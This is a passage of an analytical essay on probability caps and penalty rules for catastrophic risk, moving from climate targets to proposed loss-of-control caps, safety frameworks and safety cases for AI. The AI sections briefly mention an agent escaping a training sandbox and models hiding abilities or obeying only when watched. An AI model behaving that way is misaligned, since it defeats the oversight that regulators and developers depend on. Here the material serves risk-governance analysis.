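Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) can be nested for decisions made in stages. The planner calculates the CVaR for each situation that might arise at the last stage, treats those figures as the losses of the stage before, calculates the CVaR again, and so on back to the start. Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018), in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs*, explain that a plan that minimises this nested measure is dynamically consistent if it is the only best plan.

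If several plans tie for best, the planner may pick one that looks foolish later. Suppose a planner must use between one and two units of something that will cost either 1 or 4 per unit, with equal probability, and wants the lowest worst-case cost. The lowest possible worst case is 4, from using one unit at the high price. Using two units at the low price costs only 2, so a plan that does this still counts as optimal, even though it wastes a unit. Nested CVaR with a tail level below 50% gives the same result because it ignores outcomes outside the tail. Using one unit at either price is also optimal and wastes nothing, and a planner who rechecks each later choice can find that plan.

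Adding a stage can also raise the measured risk. Leaving out the benefit, the earlier project with a 1.5% risk and a loss of 200 has a CVaR of 200 × 0.015 / 0.1, or 30, at a tail level of 10%. With the original test as a separate stage, CVaR is 120 after a bad result and 20 after a good one. Bad results make up exactly the worst 10% of cases, so the nested CVaR is 120, although the project is no more dangerous than before.

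As a result, the planner may still refuse a free test, even though nested measures prevent changes of plan. If the benefit were 40 units, the project without the test would score 30 − 40 = −10, which is better than the 0 for stopping. With the test, the society would stop after a bad result and score 0, and because bad results make up the whole of the worst 10%, the best overall score would also be 0. Another drawback of nested measures is that the public can no longer tell from the final score how likely a disaster is.

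### Paying a price instead

The penalty rule has none of these inconsistencies, because it is a form of expected utility. Following it never requires tossing a coin or rejecting a free test, and climate economists have proposed it for setting targets when more will be learned later. However, someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and the rule does not limit total risk. With a penalty of 200 units, a society that considered each of 50 decisions separately would choose Medium every time and run a 78% risk of catastrophe. A society that also counted the later benefits that a catastrophe would cut off would choose Slow for the first 27 decisions and Medium for the last 23, but its total risk would still be about 62%.

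## Probability caps in climate policy

Governments state the best-known limit in climate policy, 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, as a temperature. In practice it works as a probability cap, because nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. The main unknown is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, use a distribution with a median of about 2.6 °C and a 5% chance of more than 5.8 °C. It has no upper limit, so no emissions plan can guarantee that warming stays below 2 °C. A planner can only limit the chance of missing the target:

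P(peak warming > 2 °C) ≤ α.

In 2011 a United Nations climate conference referred to emissions cuts with a "likely chance" of meeting the target. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Neubersch and colleagues therefore read the target as a cap of 34% on the probability of missing it.

That is much looser than the 1% caps in the four-path example, partly because crossing 2 °C is not in itself a catastrophe. Held (2020), in *Cost Risk Analysis*, explains the 2 °C limit as a precaution. A limit based on natural temperatures over the past few hundred thousand years would be about 1.5 °C, and some faith in modern society's ability to adapt raises it to 2 °C.

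### What the cap costs

Held, Kriegler and colleagues (2009), in *Efficient climate policies under technology and climate uncertainty*, looked for the best way to meet such a cap. They used MIND, a model of the world economy in which investors choose between fossil and renewable energy and technology improves over time. A 75% chance of staying below 2 °C required drastic cuts in carbon dioxide, even though they had already assumed an aggressive policy on other greenhouse gases.

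The total cost was 0.8% of gross world product. Of this, 0.3 percentage points came from uncertainty about technology and about how quickly the climate responds, which made earlier and larger investment in renewables worthwhile. A simpler method treats climate sensitivity as known and sets it at a cautious 3.6 °C, with a 75% chance that the true value is no higher, but this gave emissions cuts that were too small.

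Other estimates of the cost are higher. *Costs and Benefits of the Paris Climate Targets* (2022) puts the cost of the 2 °C target at just under 4% of world output in 2100 and the avoided damage at 2.8%. For 1.5 °C, the cost is above 5.5% and the avoided damage is 3.1%. By these estimates, neither target is worth its cost. But in *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026) weighed costs against damages using more recent estimates and found that the best policy limited warming to about 1.5 or 1.6 °C even with no target imposed. Held notes that such studies have recommended almost everything from little action for decades to the maximum possible cuts. This disagreement is the main argument for the cap, since governments can agree on a temperature while economists disagree about the loss from warming.

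Fitzpatrick and Kelly (2017), in *Probabilistic Stabilization Targets*, compare a probability cap with the policy that maximises expected welfare. In their model, the planner gradually learns the climate sensitivity while random weather moves the temperature up and down. Adding a cap lowers welfare by 4.7%, a loss 66% larger than in a version without uncertainty. The cap doesn't adjust to new information about the climate, and it forces the planner to cut emissions too sharply after a temporary run of hot weather. The 4.7% figure is only as reliable as the model's estimate of climate damage, which supporters of a cap usually distrust.

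Fitzpatrick and Kelly also found that the planner can hardly control the temperature in the short run but eventually meets the target through sustained cuts. Whether a given cap is feasible depends heavily on the model, as the table shows. *Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered* (Khabbazan, 2022) used PRICE, a version of a standard climate-economy model with uncertain climate sensitivity.

| Study | Required chance of staying below the limit | Result |
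|---|---|---|
| Held and colleagues | 75% for 2 °C | Feasible |
| Khabbazan | 66% for 2 °C | Infeasible |
| Khabbazan | 50% for 2 °C | Feasible |
| Gasser and colleagues | 95% for 2 °C | Feasible |
| Gasser and colleagues | 50% for 1.5 °C | Feasible |
| Gasser and colleagues | 95% for 1.5 °C | Infeasible |

One likely reason for the difference is that society in PRICE cannot remove more carbon dioxide than it emits until about 2160, whereas the strategies of Gasser and colleagues rely on net removal much earlier. A planner who finds a cap infeasible should therefore check the technology assumptions before concluding that the cap cannot be met.

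### One plan for every possible climate

Most studies handle uncertainty by finding the best plan for each possible climate and then looking at the spread of results. But a government can follow only one plan at a time, and it has to choose before it knows which climate it faces. Gasser and colleagues drew 600 equally likely sets of climate parameters and looked for the single plan that does best across all of them.

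For a 50% chance of staying below 2 °C, the single plan differed little from the separate plans. It reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions three years earlier than their median, and its 2030 carbon price was 8% higher. For 1.5 °C, net zero came 35 years earlier and the 2030 price was 64% higher. Under the single plan, the temperature also falls after its peak, because some of the 600 climates warm slowly and would otherwise cross the limit later. Society may have to remove more carbon dioxide than it emits for a century or more.

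Gasser and colleagues also tested caps on other kinds of harm. Keeping the loss of frozen carbon in permafrost below 30% with 66% confidence raised the 2030 carbon price by 138%, because scientists understand permafrost poorly and its thaw is hard to reverse. Sea-level rise is also uncertain, but capping its speed added little to the price because the speed can fall again.

The scenarios that the IPCC uses have been criticised because of how modellers build them. Modellers first set a limit on total emissions that should meet the target with a given probability, then estimate the resulting temperatures with a different model. They do not use those estimates to correct the emissions limit, so a scenario may miss the probability cap it was meant to satisfy.

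### How learning breaks the target

Gasser and colleagues chose their plan on the assumption that nobody learns more about the climate. According to Neubersch and colleagues, if scientists learn more, a cap runs into the two problems that Schmidt and colleagues described in 2011. An example adapted from Neubersch and colleagues, with invented costs and temperatures, shows both problems. In it, climate sensitivity is 2, 3 or 4 °C with equal probability, and the cap allows at most a 50% chance of exceeding 2 °C.

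| Emissions cuts | Cost | Warming if sensitivity is 2 °C | If 3 °C | If 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 °C | 3.75 °C | 5 °C |
| Light | 1 | 2 °C | 3 °C | 4 °C |
| Moderate | 2 | 1.3 °C | 2 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Deep | 6 | 1 °C | 1.5 °C | 2 °C |

Without knowing the true climate sensitivity, society chooses moderate cuts, which cost 2 and miss the target in one case out of three. If society learns the sensitivity first, it needs light, moderate or deep cuts, depending on the value, and the average cost rises to 3. The knowledge therefore appears harmful, as in Blau's dilemma.

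If deep cuts are impossible, moderate cuts still meet the cap before anyone learns the climate sensitivity, but no plan can meet it once the sensitivity is known to be 4 °C. Perfect knowledge turns every probability into 0 or 1, so any target that society can't be sure of meeting today becomes unreachable in some cases.

A cap on the average over all three cases would avoid both problems, but society could meet it by making no cuts when the sensitivity is 4 °C.

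### Cost-risk analysis

Schmidt and colleagues proposed replacing the cap with a penalty rule, which they called cost-risk analysis. In the example, suppose society counts crossing 2 °C as a loss of 4 units. Without knowledge, it still chooses moderate cuts, with an expected total of 2 + 4/3, or about 3.3. With knowledge, the total falls to about 2.3, so information is valuable again.

But under this rule, society makes no cuts if the sensitivity is 4 °C, because the penalty of 4 is less than the 6 that deep cuts would cost. Once the temperature is above 2 °C, further warming adds nothing to the penalty. Neubersch and colleagues found the same jump to unrestricted emissions when they ran the rule in an updated version of MIND. Few people who want a temperature target would abandon emissions cuts altogether because the target had become too expensive.

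They therefore required that if extra emissions put the best plan out of reach, society should choose the closest plan still possible. A penalty that levels off as warming rises can violate this condition. If the cost of cutting emissions rises more and more steeply, the mildest penalty that always satisfies the condition is proportional to the number of degrees above the target. With a penalty of 4 units per degree in the example, society makes moderate cuts when the sensitivity is 4 °C and accepts warming of 2.7 °C. Information is still valuable, because it lowers the expected total from 2.9 to 2.6.

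In the full model, the planner maximises

W = E[ Σ (U − β × max(0, T − 2)) × e^(−δt) ],

where the sum runs over the years t. U is the wellbeing people get from consumption in a year, T is the warming in that year, and δ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The price of each degree above the target for a year is β.

Nobody knows the right value of β directly, so the planner infers it from the official target. Held's procedure has four steps:

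1. Choose the shape of the penalty, normally a straight line that starts at 2 °C.
2. Assume that nobody will learn more about the climate, and find the best plan for different values of β. Keep the value at which the best plan has exactly the required chance, such as 66%, of staying below 2 °C.
3. Read off the emissions and investments in that plan.
4. Keep β fixed and use the rule for questions that the cap cannot handle, such as what to do after learning the climate sensitivity or after years of delay.

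This calibration makes the price implied by the cap explicit and then holds it constant. It can't show whether a 2 °C limit or a 66% chance of staying below it was a sensible choice, so if governments chose the target badly, the price will be wrong too.

### Held's consistency argument

Held argued in 2019 and 2020 that cost-risk analysis is dynamically consistent. Like other penalty rules, it never makes free information harmful. It also discounts every year at the same rate, so a later planner with the same aims has no reason to abandon the original plan. Because it sets no cap, there is always a best option.

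Held then showed that cost-risk analysis and the probability cap recommend the same plan when nobody expects to learn anything, under three assumptions: the relevant decisions come in the first half of the century, the temperature peaks later, and warming depends only on total emissions up to the peak. A tonne of carbon dioxide then does the same harm whenever society emits it, so both methods look for the cheapest way to spread a fixed total over time. The calibration makes that total the same for both. Held concludes that planners can keep using the 2 °C scenarios among the roughly 1,000 that the IPCC collected in 2014, even though the modellers set targets rather than penalties.

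Neubersch and colleagues found that cost-risk analysis and the probability cap agreed closely until about 2050. After that, cost-risk analysis cut emissions more, at an average cost of 1.5% of consumption compared with 1.3% under the cap. They thought the deeper cuts were more rational, since a society that only obeys the cap would invest in fossil fuels again to stop the temperature from falling. In the 2025 thesis *Beyond Cost-risk Analysis*, Avakumović reports that the two methods give equivalent results in a version of the MIND model where warming closely follows total emissions, so part of the earlier difference probably came from the older climate model.

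The consistency has a drawback when governments delay climate policy. Held describes a study by Roth and colleagues in which delay makes the target more expensive to reach under a cap. Under cost-risk analysis, delay lowers spending on emissions cuts, and a delay until 2050 could make the climate risk three to four times as large. The price of a degree stays the same, but the chance of meeting the target falls without anyone having to announce that the target has changed.

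### What better knowledge would be worth

Neubersch and colleagues used cost-risk analysis to estimate the value of learning the climate's response exactly. Learning it in 2015 instead of 2075 was worth between 0.15% and 0.66% of consumption every year, depending on assumptions about discounting and risk aversion. The earlier date could cut the expected cost of reducing emissions by up to a third. Held (2015) put the value of perfect climate information at hundreds of billions of euros a year under a 2 °C policy.

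With a strict target, most of the gain from learning the climate's sensitivity comes from emitting more if that sensitivity turns out to be lower than feared, while with a loose target most of it comes from lowering the risk. The gain halves if the knowledge arrives some 5 to 15 years later.

These figures are upper limits because they assume perfect knowledge. Gasser and colleagues point out that six IPCC reports have hardly narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, and that if the world limits warming, the warming signal may stay too weak to measure sensitivity much better.

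Khabbazan found that the value depends even more on how the planner defines the penalty. The table gives it as a share of welfare in a world without climate policy, for a 50% chance of meeting a 2 °C target.

| What the planner subtracts from welfare | Knowledge arrives in 2020 | Knowledge arrives in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty with one price for all years | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Estimated economic damage | 0.1% | 0.08% |
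| Penalty with a separate price for each year | About 0 | 0.07% |

Khabbazan prefers the last version because it reproduces the plan under the cap exactly and avoids the extra cost of the standard version. Both penalties fit the official target, but early climate knowledge is very valuable under one and almost worthless under the other. When Neubersch and colleagues had earlier tested penalties that rise more steeply with temperature, the value of information changed by no more than 6%. The shape of the penalty may therefore matter less than how the price changes over time, which the official target does not specify.

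### The tail of the distribution

Under one well-known distribution of climate sensitivity, very high values are likely enough that the average is infinite, so any fixed positive price per degree gives an infinite expected penalty. Held shows that the price can still be calibrated as a mathematical limit, but that limit is zero. If scientists later ruled out the most extreme sensitivities, the average would become finite but the price would stay at zero, so society would stop cutting emissions because it had learned that the worst outcomes were impossible.

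He offers two solutions. One is to stop increasing the penalty above 5 °C, roughly the temperature change in the last ice age. He argues that people who set a precautionary target do not distinguish between worlds so far outside human experience. The other is to use a distribution with a slightly thinner tail. With either solution, thinning the tail further barely changes the plan. But if the penalty stops increasing at 5 °C, a society heading for more than that would again have no reason to limit further warming, which is the problem the linear penalty was meant to fix.

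### Separating known damage from precaution

Cost-risk analysis combines every reason for avoiding 2 °C of warming into one penalty, even though economists can estimate some of the damage. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) describes a modified version by Avakumović and Blanz. They count estimated losses from lower crop yields, lower labour productivity and worse health separately, and keep a smaller penalty for everything else.

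The modelers then adjust the penalty until the plan meets the official target, here a 65% chance of staying below 2 °C. The estimated losses account for 58% of the risk that the target implies. The remaining 42% may reflect real harm that nobody has measured, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, or the target may be stricter than the harm justifies. The method doesn't show which is true, but it does show how much of the target rests on precaution.

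### What governments have done with the cap

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires governments to hold warming "well below 2 °C" but does not give a probability. Lamboll and Rogelj (2026), in *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement’s limit of well below 2 °C*, found that policy documents and studies interpret the phrase as a 66% to 90% chance of staying below 2 °C, so the accepted chance of failure can be anywhere from 10% to 34%. Lawyers have cited such figures in court, and the European Parliament has used them in a resolution, although they came from analysts, not from the treaty. Omitting a probability may have made agreement easier, but it left the strictness of the cap undecided.

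A fixed probability also becomes less protective as knowledge improves. Suppose a government plans for a 90% chance of staying below 2 °C. By 2060 it will have observed much of the warming, so the remaining uncertainty will be small and a 90% chance will allow warming just under the limit. The effect is already visible in the table, which shows the median peak warming for each probability in one climate model.

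| Required chance of staying below 2 °C | With the science of 2013–14 | With the science of 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1.83 °C | 1.85 °C |
| 83% | 1.63 °C | 1.67 °C |
| 90% | 1.54 °C | 1.57 °C |

The increases are small, but countries review their progress every five years, and each review could allow a little more warming. A planner who followed the cap strictly would see nothing wrong with this, since the original margin was there to cover ignorance. Lamboll and Rogelj reply that a world at 1.95 °C is not "well below" 2 °C in any ordinary sense. They propose a limit on median warming of 1.65 to 1.8 °C, which does not rise as uncertainty shrinks. This is still a probability cap, since it allows a 50% chance of exceeding a lower temperature. But it would not tighten if scientists found extreme warming to be more likely than they had thought and the median stayed the same.

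Goodwin et al. (2018) suggest relying less on forecasts by having governments adjust emissions cuts every decade according to the warming observed so far, instead of fixing all future cuts now. They simulated this approach for targets from 1.5 °C to 4.5 °C. It can work because the temperature rises gradually and governments can measure how close it is to the limit, so it would not help against a disaster that gives no measurable warning.

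## Probability caps proposed for AI

The caps proposed for AI cover disasters that have never happened, whereas governments can measure how close the global temperature is to its limit. The main such disaster is loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and may cause human extinction or another catastrophe. Most of the proposed figures come from nuclear power and aviation, where regulators have long used probability limits.

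### The proposed figures

In a late-2024 article in Time, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once public AI safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to loss of control. A developer could still build general-purpose AI if it demonstrated to a regulator that its model's loss-of-control risk was below "say, 0.002% per year".

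The Observatory describes 0.002% as the limit society accepts for nuclear reactors. The American rule cited in *Affirmative safety* (2024) sets a limit five times as high, requiring designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, or 0.01% a year. The treaty's figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

*Affirmative safety* argues that regulators should set a cap for each kind of danger from AI, and gives eight examples with illustrative figures. The table compares some of these figures with the treaty's cap and with limits from other industries collected in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

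| Proposal or rule | Event | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Loss of control | 1 in 50,000 | Per model per year |
| *Affirmative safety* | Widespread loss of control | 1 in 100,000 | Not stated |
| *Affirmative safety* | Unprecedented concentration of power through AI | 1 in 1,000 | Not stated |
| US reactor designs | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor per year |
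| UK nuclear industry | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Per plant per year |
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | Per flight-hour |

The 1 in 100,000 cap has no stated unit, so its strictness is unclear. It is twice as strict as the treaty's cap if it covers one model for one year, and far stricter if it covers all AI for a century. The treaty caps the risk from each model each year but does not limit the total risk across models and years. A model that just meets the treaty's cap every year has a 0.2% chance of escaping control over a century. With fifty such models and independent risks, the chance that at least one escapes is about 9.5%.

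The example caps in *Affirmative safety* also depend heavily on how disasters are sorted into categories. The cap for a concentration of power is a hundred times higher than the one for loss of control, although a permanent dictatorship could also be an existential catastrophe. A developer that just met all eight caps could have up to a 0.22% chance of at least one of the eight harms happening.

The physicist Max Tegmark has called on developers to calculate the probability of losing control of their systems. A regulator could compare that probability with a cap, but someone would still have to choose the cap.

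All these loss-of-control figures are much lower than 0.28%, the one-off extinction risk at which one economic model found AI no longer worth developing. At the treaty's limit, a single AI model would take about 140 years to accumulate that much risk. The economic figure comes from weighing the risk against faster growth, whereas the treaty's limit comes from another industry and doesn't account for AI's benefits.

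### Bans on superintelligence

Some lawmakers want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This resembles a probability cap of zero. No option could meet a zero cap on catastrophe from every cause, because even Stop carries a 0.1% risk in the four-path example. If the cap covered only catastrophes caused by superintelligence, the only sure way to comply would be not to build it, since no evidence can show that a probability is exactly zero.

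In practice, a ban on superintelligence is a standard on capability, much like a rule that keeps a river warm enough for fish. Officials have to judge whether a system is too capable, which is easier to check than how likely it is to cause a disaster. But the ban also excludes a superintelligence that would have been safe, and it permits a system just below the limit that might still help someone make a virus.

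In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but OpenAI has not said where it should lie.

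OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it easily and compare it between companies. But two models with the same score can differ in the tools they can use, who has access to them and how well their developers trained them to refuse harmful requests. So a limit on perplexity can slow the whole field without measuring how dangerous any one model is.

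### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of limit. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards before going ahead. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. For instance, it could cap the number of percentage points by which a model may raise the probability of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime.

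Training compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are highly unreliable. Capabilities are a better guide to danger than compute and can be measured more reliably than risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold, and then testing models against it.

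For example, suppose 100 groups a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, each with a one in 10 million chance of success. A regulator allows a new model to add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability that some group succeeds. Divided among the 100 groups, that allows each group's chance to rise by one in a million, to 11 times its previous level. That multiple is the capability threshold, and the developer can run trials to see how much the model helps people with the steps involved.

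Safeguards raise the threshold. If they stop nine groups in ten from getting any help, the model is allowed to raise each remaining group's chance by one in 100,000, to about 100 times its previous level. The threshold also depends on the number of groups. If 1,000 groups are trying instead of 100, a model without safeguards is allowed only to double each group's chance. Nobody knows how many groups are trying, so a capability threshold that looks precise can rest on a guess.

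Koessler and colleagues still see good reasons to set the risk threshold first. Doing so can direct safety spending to where it reduces risk most, and it leaves developers free to find better safeguards than those known when the regulator made the rule. Setting the limit before the model is trained also keeps a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable because it has already paid for the training.

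However, the limit rewards companies for producing low estimates of risk. Someone also has to decide how to weigh the harms of a general-purpose technology against its benefits and the cost of safeguards. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds.

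Two years later, companies were still relying mostly on capability thresholds. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and listed what remained unsolved, deliberately without proposing solutions. They object that capability thresholds show whether a harm is possible but often leave out outside factors, such as who might want to cause it. They also find that companies often leave no safety margin for errors in testing.

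Companies tend to judge each danger separately, and rarely explain how they would add the dangers up or whether one unacceptable risk should block a model that is otherwise safe. Separate capability thresholds, like separate caps for each oil depot, therefore don't limit the combined risk, and they also lack the probabilities needed to calculate it.

### What company frameworks commit to

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They could define them by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published since the summit.

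Two researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, and a company could earn a high score with badly chosen thresholds. Stelling and colleagues did the research at SaferAI, which also helped write the third-ranked framework, from the technology company G42. But they published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check the scoring.

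No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, or described a process for choosing a tolerance. But several defined the harm, as the table shows.

| Company | Harm the framework aims to prevent | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated |
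| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Not stated |

These statements are only half of a probability cap, because they define the disaster but not the acceptable chance of it. A company with such a framework can release almost any model without contradicting it. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria at all for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, because it regarded its thresholds there as exploratory. xAI also stated no tolerance for loss of control.

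AI developers often use words such as "acceptable" instead of a numerical probability cap. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models "to acceptable levels". Anthropic released a new version in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had finished scoring.

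The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed for marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that its model would add little risk. Each such decision can be reasonable, but together they can remove any limit on the total risk. Suppose each release may add 0.1 percentage points to the current risk of catastrophe. After 20 releases, the total could rise by 2 points without any developer breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues warn of such a "boiling frog" dynamic.

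OpenAI has since applied its thresholds. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In September, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. So a company can act on capability limits and accidents without a probability cap.

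### How far the comparison with reactors and aircraft holds

Regulators can use very small probabilities for reactors and aircraft because engineers have records of how often pumps, valves and engines fail, and accepted models of how those failures combine. Safety practices in these industries also developed through small improvements after accidents.

Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why AI is different. Some harms might be global or irreversible, so there would be no chance to learn from them. Capabilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, so last year's record is a poor guide. Unlike a mechanical part, a model might also conceal dangerous abilities during a test. Estimates of the risk from AI are therefore mostly judgments, such as Ord's 10% over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.1% a year for all AI, about fifty times what the treaty would allow a single model.

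The comparison is even weaker for software. Testing cannot confirm that a program meets aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, so regulators depend heavily on how engineers write and check it. An AI model is more like that software than like an engine, but nobody writes its behaviour line by line. A regulator who applies aviation's limit to AI does not automatically gain the engineering knowledge that supports the limit in aviation.

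The 0.002% limit may also be too high given how severe the outcome could be. If loss of control killed everyone, a model at the limit would expose each person to a one in 50,000 risk of death per year. That is a fifth of the level the UK nuclear industry treats as unacceptable, but 20 times the level it treats as broadly acceptable. The expected deaths from one such model would be 164,000 a year. Most reactor accidents would kill far fewer people, so the same probability limit gives much weaker protection when the accident is extinction.

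These objections count more against copying the numbers than against copying the methods. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants regulators to treat AI like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a company releases a model. Developers can build in redundancy without knowing the exact probability that all the layers will fail.

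### An unverifiable cap and the burden of proof

Supporters can reply that a cap shifts the burden of proof even if nobody can verify compliance. The developer must show that a project is safe enough, whereas without a cap a critic must show that it is dangerous, which is hard before a disaster happens. Uncertainty then counts against going ahead. *Affirmative safety* centres its proposal on this shift and points out that manufacturers in many high-risk industries already carry the burden. Bishop's standard for the condor works the same way.

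The developer's argument can take the form of a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop and deploy. Typically, the developer argues that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try.

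Developers could offer evidence other than a long record without accidents, which would take 150,000 years for one model under the treaty's cap. *Affirmative safety* suggests testing how well developers understand a model's internal workings. In one test, examiners prepare models that behave identically, some of which follow instructions only when they detect that someone is watching. The developer has to tell them apart by their internal reasoning alone. Failing would be a good reason to doubt any claim of a probability as low as one in 50,000, though passing would not establish it.

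Even when nobody can verify that a developer is meeting a cap, it can be clear that the developer has broken it. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10% to 25%. That figure covers AI as a whole, but an estimate of even 1% for a particular model by its developer's own staff would exceed every loss-of-control cap in the table. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance lets others see when a company later weakens its standards.

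Requiring developers to prove that they meet a cap can make the choice of number irrelevant. If no developer can show that its risk is below even 1%, caps of 0.002%, 0.2% and 1% all forbid the same projects, and any of them works as a ban until the evidence improves. Supporters of a moratorium may accept this, but it should be defended as a moratorium. If the regulator instead accepts weak evidence, the cap permits almost any project and makes the decision look more precise than it is. The number matters only when the evidence is good enough to distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 0.002% one.

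Safety cases may also give false reassurance. Ziosi and colleagues note that they suit mature technology and are less useful when the dangers are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. All 12 companies scored 10% or less on having a process for finding new kinds of risk.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices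 and investigations of incidents in which models misbehave.

A burden of proof also requires someone who can reject the proof. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers must meet it. Under the AI frameworks, a company usually writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges its own arguments. As Constantin points out, OpenAI's proposal for shared limits does not settle who would check that developers comply or what would happen if they didn't. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, but it can't fine a company for exceeding an acceptable probability of disaster that the company never stated.

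## When every path for AI exceeds the cap

If AI companies stated an acceptable probability of disaster, some of their own researchers' estimates would far exceed it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. A month later Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a figure of about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), but did not claim precision or specify a period.

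Spread evenly, a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year. That is 500 times the proposed treaty's limit for a single model, and ten times the combined risk of fifty models at that limit.

One low estimate comes from a commenter on the forum post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, who puts the chance that anyone builds artificial general intelligence before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. The chance that such a system kills everyone by then can be no higher, which would satisfy the treaty's cap. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, as calling all such numbers "a wild guess". The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

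The high estimates are forecasts for the present course, including the race between companies. If they are right, the present course exceeds the cap, but another path might still meet it. Irving gives his 50% estimate as a reason to pause AI development now, which only makes sense if pausing would lower the risk.

### How a cap becomes impossible to meet

The most discussed cause is competition. A country or company can stop its own projects, but its rivals may continue theirs, and everyone bears the resulting risk.

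Other dangers can have the same effect. In an earlier example, a society faced a 5% risk of extinction without advanced AI and about 3% with it. A 1% cap on extinction from all causes would rule out both options.

A society may also learn how dangerous AI is only after it has chosen a path. Irving expects the main disagreements about AI safety to remain open until it is too late to change course. Suppose a society takes the Slow path under a 1% cap and discovers halfway that its systems are much more dangerous than it thought. Continuing carries a 6% risk of disaster, and shutting down still carries a 2% risk because thieves have already copied the systems. Neither option meets the cap, much as a climate target can become unreachable once scientists learn that the climate is very sensitive to greenhouse gases.

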